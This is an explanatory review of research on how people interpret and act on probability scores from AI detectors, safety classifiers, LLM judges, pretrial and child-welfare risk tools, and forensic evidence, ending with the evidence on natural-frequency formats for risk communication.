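Familiarity with rain probabilities didn't help much. Dutch media had used them since 1975 and Greek mass media did not use them, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens misunderstood them. Across all five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). The Dutch weather service had added to the confusion by explaining a 10 to 30% chance as rain "almost nowhere", which describes how much of a region gets rain rather than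 how likely rain is.

The three answer options may have made people look more confused than they were. When they could answer freely, many repeated the probability, for instance as a 3 in 10 chance of rain. But several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, which resembles Jigsaw's explanation of a Perspective score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* describes a later American study of 450 college students, about half of whom understood the forecast. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) lists the same two mistakes, reading the percentage as the share of the area or of the time in which it will rain.

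Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have them, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. He discovered the misunderstanding only after he began describing the risk as a number of patients, which seemed to worry people less.

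A teacher can misread the percentage from an AI-text detector in the same way. A GPTZero score of 30% for "AI" is the model's confidence, but a teacher who takes it as a share of the text will conclude that AI wrote about a third of the essay. The teacher is then certain that the student used AI, just as someone who reads a 30% chance of rain as "rain in 30% of the region" is certain that it will rain somewhere. Copyleaks does report a share of the text, so a teacher may make the opposite mistake and take a small flagged passage for a small chance that the student used AI at all.

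GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* warns users not to read its percentage as the share of a text that AI wrote. In its example, a human article that ChatGPT had polished scored 4% for AI, 57% for mixed and 39% for human. GPTZero explains the 4% as meaning that it would believe AI wrote the whole text in 4 out of 100 cases, but it doesn't say what the 100 cases are, which shows how hard the number is to explain. A teacher who saw only "4% AI" might assume that AI had hardly touched the article, although "mixed" was the most likely class and the correct one. The warning shows that GPTZero expects this mistake, but not how many teachers or journalists make it.

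### Confidence taken for severity

A high score can make a violation seem more severe as well as more certain. A classifier might give a sharp photo of a shove a violence score of 0.95 and a blurred photo of a massacre 0.60, because the shove is easier to recognise. A moderator who reviews the highest scores first would then see the shove before the massacre.

Processed meat is a well-known public case of this confusion. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put it in Group 1, the category for things known to cause cancer in humans. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes much of the alarm that followed to the announcement not making this distinction clear. This is one episode, not an experiment, so it can't show how often people confuse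 the two.

Having a language model put the numbers into words may not solve the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, samples from simulated predictions. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely an event was, such as "very unlikely", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the correct summary figures did not fix this. Most of the models were small, but an organisation that uses a model to write its reports should still check the words against the scores.

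### Weak evidence that backfires

In some experiments, evidence of guilt wrongly made a suspect look more innocent. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which 494 and 411 participants read a summary of a theft trial. The forensic evidence varied in strength, and the expert expressed that strength either in words or as a number.

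In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, Perkins describes how people responded to the weakest evidence. Those who read that the findings were 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made a mark than if it had not became slightly more convinced of the suspect's guilt, as they should have. Others read that the same evidence offered "weak or limited" support, and they became less convinced. Martire and colleagues found no such reversal when the weak evidence pointed towards innocence.

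People who receive weak evidence for a claim can consider it less likely to be true than people who receive none. This is called the weak evidence effect, and it also occurs outside courtrooms. Brown University (2011) reported it in experiments where people judged whether predictions would come true. In a later experiment by Martire's group, summarised by Morrison and colleagues, 64% of participants showed the effect when the expert used words alone, 32% when participants also saw the full scale of phrases with the matching numbers, and 13% when the expert gave only a number.

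The reaction is arguably reasonable when a person chooses what evidence to report. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a paper by Harris, Corner and Hahn about faint praise. If a referee who knows a job candidate well says only that she is punctual, an employer can sensibly infer that the referee had nothing better to say. Jurors might similarly assume that a prosecution expert would have presented stronger evidence if there were any. An automatic detector scores every item by the same procedure and does not select what to report, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

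Low percentages can lead to a similar mistake even if nobody uses the word "weak". Suppose 1 essay in 100 is machine-written, and an essay has a feature that is 4.5 times as common in machine-written essays as in human ones. The feature raises the chance that the essay is machine-written from 1% to 4.3%. A teacher who sees "4.3%" will probably feel reassured, although the feature is evidence that the essay is machine-written. Without the base rate, the teacher can't tell whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability.

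### What language models know and what people think they know

An LLM judge often explains its verdict in writing, and readers may use the explanation to gauge the judge's reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this with ordinary questions. Each of the 301 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions, in most cases with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its token probabilities.

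People who read the models' normal explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly, and participants used to better performance would have expected too much. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

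In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". A long justification from an LLM judge may therefore make its grade more convincing without helping readers judge whether it is correct.

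The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In these cases, people's trust followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model, and across these experiments participants chose its answer 82% of the time. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

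### Are the readers or the numbers to blame?

Gigerenzer and colleagues mostly blame misreadings on the people who issue the numbers. They argue that a forecast giving a 30% chance without specifying what the 30% refers to leaves readers to decide that for themselves. In their view, people reason well enough but go wrong because the information is bad.

Some of the evidence supports this. The weak evidence effect was about five times as common with words as with numbers. In Thompson and Schumann's study, a change in wording cut the share of students who committed the prosecutor's fallacy from 22% to 4%. But the share who ignored the match altogether rose from 8% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who read the new wording, which mentioned the 20,000 people, also ended up further from the answer Bayes' rule gives, with an average of 53% compared with 72% for the others.

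Explaining the statistic helps only slightly. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony, with or without an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. According to Morrison and colleagues, 13% of those who heard the explanation gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Only 3% of those who heard the explanation and 0.7% of those who didn't updated their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. These figures leave out people who started at even odds, for whom the fallacy and the correct calculation give the same result. Other formats may work better, particularly natural frequencies, which state risks as counts.

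Some apparent errors may reflect reasonable doubts about the evidence. In many of the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a likelihood ratio of a million changed the typical participant's beliefs no more than a ratio below ten should have. A juror who suspects that laboratories wrongly declare a match once in 100 cases would be right to treat the million as roughly 100. Such doubts could also explain why Martire's participants found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, and why Thompson and Newman's participants gave a DNA match more weight than a shoeprint match with the same ratio. But only very strong doubts would justify treating a million as less than ten.

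Expertise helps in some cases. Morrison and colleagues describe a study that asked people whether statements from real trials were correct. Some of the statements contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic medicine students accepted the fallacious statements 69% of the time, forensic science students 32%, and criminal justice professionals 15%. Physicians did worse on the significance tests that medical papers rely on. In *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011), 246 physicians at two academic hospitals took a short quiz on these tests, and more than 90% of the answers were wrong. *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment* found no significant difference between 29 physicians and 21 other health workers in their estimates of breast cancer risk before and after a mammogram, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

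Even a reader who knows Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and experts may disagree widely about it. Course material from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinicians who estimated the chance of several diagnoses for the same patient. Their estimates for active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%. Many gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, although only one of the diagnoses could be true. A teacher estimating how likely a student is to have cheated, before seeing the detector's score, has much less training for the task than those clinicians had for theirs.

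## How scores change decisions

Someone who has read a probability correctly still has to decide what to do about it. A simple rule is to compare the probability with how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. In experiments, people follow displayed scores less closely than this rule requires, and how much a bad score harms their decisions depends largely on what else they know.

### Acting when the probability is high enough

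The threshold for acting on a calibrated score is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. At that score, acting and doing nothing have the same expected loss. If p is the probability that an item is harmful, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × the loss from a false alarm, and the expected loss from doing nothing is p × the loss from a miss.

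The rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm. It depends only on how harmful one kind of mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to estimate the harm of either mistake on its own.

Suppose a platform considers a wrongful suspension three times as bad as a harmful message that stays up. It should then suspend a sender only if the probability that the message is harmful is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. An overconfident classifier gives 100 messages a score of 0.87, but only 60 of them are harmful. A moderator who trusts the scores suspends all 100 senders. If each harmful message left up counts as 1 unit of harm, the 40 wrongful suspensions add up to 120 units, twice the 60 that would have resulted from leaving all the messages up.

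The same scores do no damage if the platform only uses them to choose messages for human review. If a wasted review is a loss of 1 unit and a missed harmful message is a loss of 9, the platform should review any message with more than a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Both the score of 0.87 and the true rate of 0.60 are above that threshold. Reviewing the 100 messages wastes 40 units, while ignoring them would lose 540. For this use, the danger is scores that are too low. If 100 messages score 0.02 but 15 of them are harmful, the platform reviews none of them and loses 135 units, when reviewing them all would have wasted only 85. A buyer therefore needs to know how well a classifier is calibrated near the buyer's own threshold, which an average over all scores does not show.

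Errors in the opposite direction also cause problems. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, imagine a cancer model that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that it is wrong. If the model is underconfident, the doctor wastes time on cases it had right. If it is overconfident, some patients get unnecessary treatment and others miss treatment they need.

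### What people do with a displayed confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether seeing a model's well-calibrated confidence helps people decide when to trust it. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each worker judged 40 people, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the workers saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

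Workers who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when the confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. Workers who didn't see it switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The effect appeared even among workers who, to switch, had to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer.

But the workers' final answers were no more accurate. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When the model was unsure, the workers were usually unsure too, so rejecting its answer didn't help. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence would help more if people knew things the model did not. They had tried to create that situation by withholding marital status from the model for half of the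 workers and telling those workers about it, but this made little difference.

Newer experiments give mixed results on how strongly people react to displayed confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help. Confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. The difference was reliable but small, at 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

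People can also underuse good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose when they saw its answers, but only to 49.8%. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to change it.

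### Noticing that a score is wrong

The confidence in Zhang's experiment was accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when it isn't. In the experiment, 126 people looked at photos and identified the city as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. People without help were right about 65% of the time. Everyone did 10 practice photos, answered questions about the AI and then did 30 more photos. They never learned which answers were right.

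Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%) recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right, which is unsurprising because they had only their own guesses to compare it with. A teacher who never finds out whether a flagged student cheated is in the same position.

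The wrong confidence still affected their decisions. People with the overconfident AI followed its advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated AI, and followed more wrong advice. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points in the calibrated group. People with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice and gained only 6.5 points. A 10-point error in confidence reduced the benefit of the AI's help by almost half.

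In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants before the practice photos whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also revealed the correct answer after each practice photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. This time, 74% of the people who used the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

| Overconfident AI | No warning or feedback | Warning and feedback |
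|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Adopted the AI's advice | 70% | 46% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. People followed less bad advice after the warning, but they also rejected more good advice. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

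The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. People who took the example literally would have corrected too much. Li and colleagues did not test a warning that stated the actual gap. Everyone who got the warning also got the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that adding "scores may be overconfident" to a product does not solve the problem.

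With enough feedback, people can learn to correct the scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence in that judgement. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were told the correct answer after every round. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

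People with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, close to the 86% of the group with the standard AI. An underconfident AI didn't prevent learning either. People had much more trouble when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never learned to do clearly better than chance.

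These were ideal conditions for learning, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have been correct 97% of the time, and the error in the confidence never changed. Few users of safety classifiers find out the correct answer after each decision. A content moderator might learn this way if a second person regularly checks their decisions, but a judge who sees one score a year will not.

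### The case for deliberately uncalibrated advice

Even if a developer fixes the calibration, people may not act on the probabilities as given. According to prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One version of its formula is

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Under prospect theory's probability weighting formula with γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans, a displayed 90% feels to people like 79%, and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in reverse, so a system would display about 90% to make people act as if the chance were 79%.

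One study tested a correction from prospect theory on forecasts of rain and loan repayment. In the rain experiment, 150 people in five groups said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts was not enough to align people's decisions with them. Adding the correction produced a significantly higher correlation between forecasts and decisions than any alternative, including calibration alone. People's stated trust was about the same in all groups. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since someone who doesn't mind getting wet has good reason to ignore a moderate chance of rain.

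Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, measured accuracy. Their participants dated paintings, identified cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes, answering on a slider before and after seeing advice. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, used in place of an AI's, and was roughly calibrated. In the first round of data, people changed their answer only about half the time.

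The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, and then searched for the displayed confidence that would make the final answers most accurate. If A is the strength of the original advice on the logit scale, the display showed

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α|A| + β)))

The recommended answer stayed the same. The number β sets the minimum confidence displayed, which would be 73% with β = 1. The best setting made the displayed confidence considerably higher than it should have been.

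In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. Among British participants, who did only two of the tasks, the advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities and 5.2 overall. These results contradict the view that people always decide best with calibrated scores.

The likely explanation is that the advice was much more accurate than the people. It was right 78 to 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64 to 73%, so anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were largest on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. In the city experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only 5 percentage points more accurate than people alone, overconfidence did harm. The improvement might also fade with experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave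 no feedback on individual answers, and participants who got such feedback in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. The method also aims to make answers accurate while counting both kinds of error equally, which is a problem when one kind is worse than the other. A head teacher who considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed case needs the true probability to apply that judgement. If the score is inflated, she loses that choice without knowing it.

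### When the user knows something the classifier does not

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also criticise ordinary calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated score can make the best policy almost impossible to find for people who have information of their own. They accept that applying the threshold rule to a calibrated score is the best policy for someone who uses only the score, but organisations keep people involved because of the other information they have.

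In an invented example, a detector gives 100 essays a score of 0.4 and another 100 a score of 0.6, and both scores are calibrated. The teacher has read the essays and their edit histories, and is suspicious of some of the essays.

| | Teacher suspicious | Teacher not suspicious | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | 36 of 40 machine-written (90%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 40 of 100 |
| Score 0.6 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60 of 100 |

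At a score of 0.6, the teacher is suspicious because of the same polished style that the detector reacted to, so the suspicion adds no new evidence. At 0.4, the teacher is suspicious because the edit history shows large blocks of pasted text. The detector does not have access to the edit history, so this suspicion does add evidence.

With a threshold of 0.8, the teacher should accuse only the students who wrote the 40 suspicious essays with the lower score. A sensible person wouldn't do this without seeing the table, because it means accusing the student whose suspicious essay scored 0.4 and sparing the one whose equally suspicious essay scored 0.6. If a false accusation counts as a loss of 4 and a miss as a loss of 1, this policy has the lowest total loss, 80. Among policies that never treat a higher score as weaker evidence, the best is to accuse nobody, which has a total loss of 100.

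Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist. Their remedy is a property they call human alignment. It means that if one case has at least as high a score as another, and the user is at least as suspicious of it, its true probability is at least as high. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the detector would show a suspicious teacher 0.9 instead of 0.4 and leave the 0.6 unchanged. The drawback is that the teacher must give an opinion before seeing a score, and the developer needs labelled cases that include such opinions.

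*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw an AI's confidence and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' own by biasing which cards they saw. When a player's first guess was the less likely colour, players with the better-aligned AI switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than players with the worst-aligned AI.

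Recalibrating the worst-aligned AI brought a much smaller improvement, about 2 points. The groups with different alignment also saw different samples of cards, which may explain part of the larger difference between them, although the analysis adjusted for the players' first guesses. So there is good evidence that alignment matters, but not yet that developers can easily create it.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

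Researchers can't ethically give officials false scores to see how their high-stakes decisions change, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave false scores to child-welfare hotline staff. The hotline has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which calls to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks cases by the predicted risks that a child will be removed from home and that someone will call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

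For some time, the software entered zeros for some of the families' data, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

The tool changed which cases the screeners chose. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but for cases whose correct removal score was 18 or higher, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow the tool blindly, investigating 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

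Screeners were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners had more trouble spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

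De-Arteaga and colleagues say the screeners likely succeeded because they heard the calls and could look up the correct records themselves, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had the score might rely on it more. Most of the errors were also small. Even with their own information, screeners investigated more than half of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, though some of those calls may have justified an investigation.

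### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Supporters expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies that found either no effect or a much smaller drop than hoped. They report broad agreement that this is in large part because judges differ widely in how often they follow the recommendations.

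Uneven use of a score can also create unfairness that is not in the score itself. The review summarises a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when those defendants were Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had widened racial gaps in investigations.

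Judges also respond differently to different kinds of error. In Maryland, where human mistakes led to some wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The error rate of the recommendations alone would therefore not predict how many wrong sentences result.

### Vanderbilt turns off its detector

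Some institutions decide that their staff should not see a score. Vanderbilt University announced on August 16, 2023 that it was disabling Turnitin's detector of AI-written text. *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) explains the decision with a calculation. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. If the detector had existed then, it could have wrongly labelled about 750 papers as partly written by AI.

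The calculation is sound for 2022 because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November, so nearly all the papers must have been written by people. It also turns a rate into a number of students, which any administrator can understand. But it covers only one of the two harms in the threshold rule, and it doesn't show how likely a flagged student is to have cheated, which depends on the base rate. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers, 48% of its flags would be correct if 1% of the papers were AI-written, and 91% if 10% were. A university with a threshold of 0.8 could act on a flag alone in the second case but not in the first.

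Vanderbilt University also had reasons that don't depend on this arithmetic. Turnitin had switched the detector on with less than 24 hours' notice, had at first offered no way to turn it off, and had not explained in detail how it worked. The university also cited evidence that detectors are more likely to flag work by non-native English speakers, and it worried about the privacy of student work if it used another company's detector.

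The lack of explanation is perhaps the strongest reason. Screeners in Allegheny County could correct a bad score because they had the records behind it, but an instructor with a Turnitin percentage has nothing similar to check. The university advised instructors to collect evidence by comparing a paper with the student's earlier work, looking for invented sources and talking to the student. Instructors could also do this when they have a score, but the Allegheny evidence suggests that people catch errors mainly by using independent information.

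### Showing the cost of a decision

If people find it hard to combine a probability with the consequences of mistakes, software could do it for them. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) proposes this for wearable devices that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The doctor would see the expected cost of acting on the model's prediction instead of the model's confidence.

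A false alarm costs $690 in this scheme, with $614 for a confirmatory test and $76 for a doctor's review. The cost of a miss is the patient's yearly stroke risk multiplied by $44,929, the cost of treating a stroke. The table applies these costs to a patient with a 30% chance of atrial fibrillation and leaves out the fixed cost of screening.

| Yearly stroke risk if missed | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
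|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 0.381 | $337 | $483 |
| 3.7% | $1,662 | 0.293 | $499 | $483 |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 0.218 | $741 | $483 |

The confidence is 30% in every row, but testing is cheaper only for the two higher-risk patients. A doctor shown only "30%" would have to work this out alone.

Bench tested whether expected costs are better than confidence for choosing which predictions to set aside. On the original data, choosing by expected cost lowered the average cost of the remaining predictions by 3.5% at the lowest stroke risk and 13.2% at the highest. With moderate noise added to the signals, the reduction was still 12.9% at the highest risk, but the cost rose by 0.5% at the lowest. Part of the benefit came from better thresholds, since the differences shrank when both methods used a threshold of 0.5. The cost model, which Bench calls a toy, assigns no cost to setting a prediction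 aside.

An expected cost is also only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it. If the true chance for the patient in the last row were 15% instead of 30%, not testing would cost $371 and testing $587, so the display would favour the wrong choice. Bench warns that a cost shown without its assumptions could seem more objective than it is. The dollar figures leave out what a stroke means to the patient. No clinicians took part in the study, and Bench writes that any effect on their understanding, trust or decisions "requires direct evaluation with intended users".

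## Formats tested in risk communication research

No doctor has yet used Bench's cost display, but psychologists have spent about thirty years testing simpler ways to present a risk. They have replaced percentages with counts, or added pictures, ranges and words, and measured what people understood. Nearly all these trials used risks the researchers already knew, so their results apply more directly to a detector with measured error rates than to a raw score.

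### Natural frequencies

The best-tested format replaces percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts that all come from one starting group. The table shows the same detector in both formats.

| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1% of messages are harmful | 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful |
| Correct flags | The detector flags 90% of harmful messages | The detector flags 9 of these 10 |
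| False flags | It flags 10% of harmless messages | It also flags 99 of the other 990 |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) | 9 / (9 + 99) |
| Chance that a flagged message is harmful | about 8% | 9 of 108 |

With percentages, a reader has to multiply two pairs of numbers, add the results and divide, while natural frequencies only require adding 9 and 99. These counts already reflect the base rate, because the 99 false flags come from 990 harmless messages, so the reader can get the right answer without remembering the 1,000 or the 10.

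Other kinds of count don't have this advantage. For example, the counts in "The detector flags 90 of 100 harmful messages and 10 of 100 harmless ones" come from two separate groups. A reader who adds the 90 and the 10 will conclude that 90 of 100 flags are correct, which is true only if half of all messages are harmful.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, compared percentages with natural frequencies in a study of 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted 15 problems in both formats, seeing the two versions of a problem a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. When the problems gave the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, students solved 16% of those stated in percentages and 46% of those stated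 in natural frequencies.

Some problems gave only the two figures needed for the answer. For the detector, these would be the share of messages that it flags and the share that are both flagged and harmful. Students solved 28% of these shorter problems when the figures were percentages and 50% when they were natural frequencies. Leaving out unnecessary figures helped students who were given percentages, but switching to natural frequencies helped more.

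The most common error, which accounted for about 14% of all answers, was to give the share of all cases that had both the condition and a positive result. For the detector, this error would give 9 in 1,000 instead of the correct 9 in 108. A report should therefore name the group each count belongs to, as in "9 of the 108 flagged messages".

Doctors also do better with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the right answer with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from percentages how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, and that 87% could after learning to translate percentages into natural frequencies. That improvement reflects the training as well as the format.

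McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 papers and estimated that 4% of people solve Bayesian reasoning problems stated in percentages and 24% solve those stated in natural frequencies, so about three quarters still fail with the better format. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) takes its title from this estimate. Both figures are for problems presented without a picture or other help, and the plausible range for natural frequencies is 13% to 40%.

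### Why most readers still fail

Weber and colleagues studied what the unsuccessful readers do. They asked 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to solve one problem in each format and write down their calculations. When given natural frequencies, 49% of the students first converted them back into percentages or probabilities.

| Format of the problem | Format the student calculated with | Correct answers |
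|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Percentages | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues suggest that the students were following a habit from school, where German textbooks solve most of these problems with probabilities. Some may also have thought that counting was not proper mathematics. The students chose their own method, so the table doesn't establish that counting caused their success. But greater ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A subgroup with more mathematical training solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the others, yet was no more likely to calculate with counts.

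The benefit also varied between the two problems in the study. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 51% on a problem about heroin addiction, but only from 19% to 22% on one about drunk drivers. The heroin problem had easier numbers, which may partly explain the difference. An organisation can't assume that its own readers will match the average gain of 20 percentage points found in a meta-analysis.

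*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews evidence that people do much worse on problems that need more than one numerical operation, even when each operation is easy.

A report about a detector can avoid this difficulty by printing the 9 of 108, which the trials asked people to work out. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes a study in which medical students saw diagrams that already contained every relevant number and only had to find the right one. They succeeded 70 to 73% of the time with probabilities and about 80% with natural frequencies, so the format made much less difference than usual. These were advanced students who knew about diagnostic tests, and a school governor might more easily pick the wrong number.

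Natural frequencies are not better than probabilities for every question. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* tested questions about joint events, such as how many people both have a disease and test positive. Fenwick and colleagues report that people did better with probabilities in three of the five ways of presenting the data. The probability versions already showed the answer, while the natural frequency versions required people to find two numbers and combine them.

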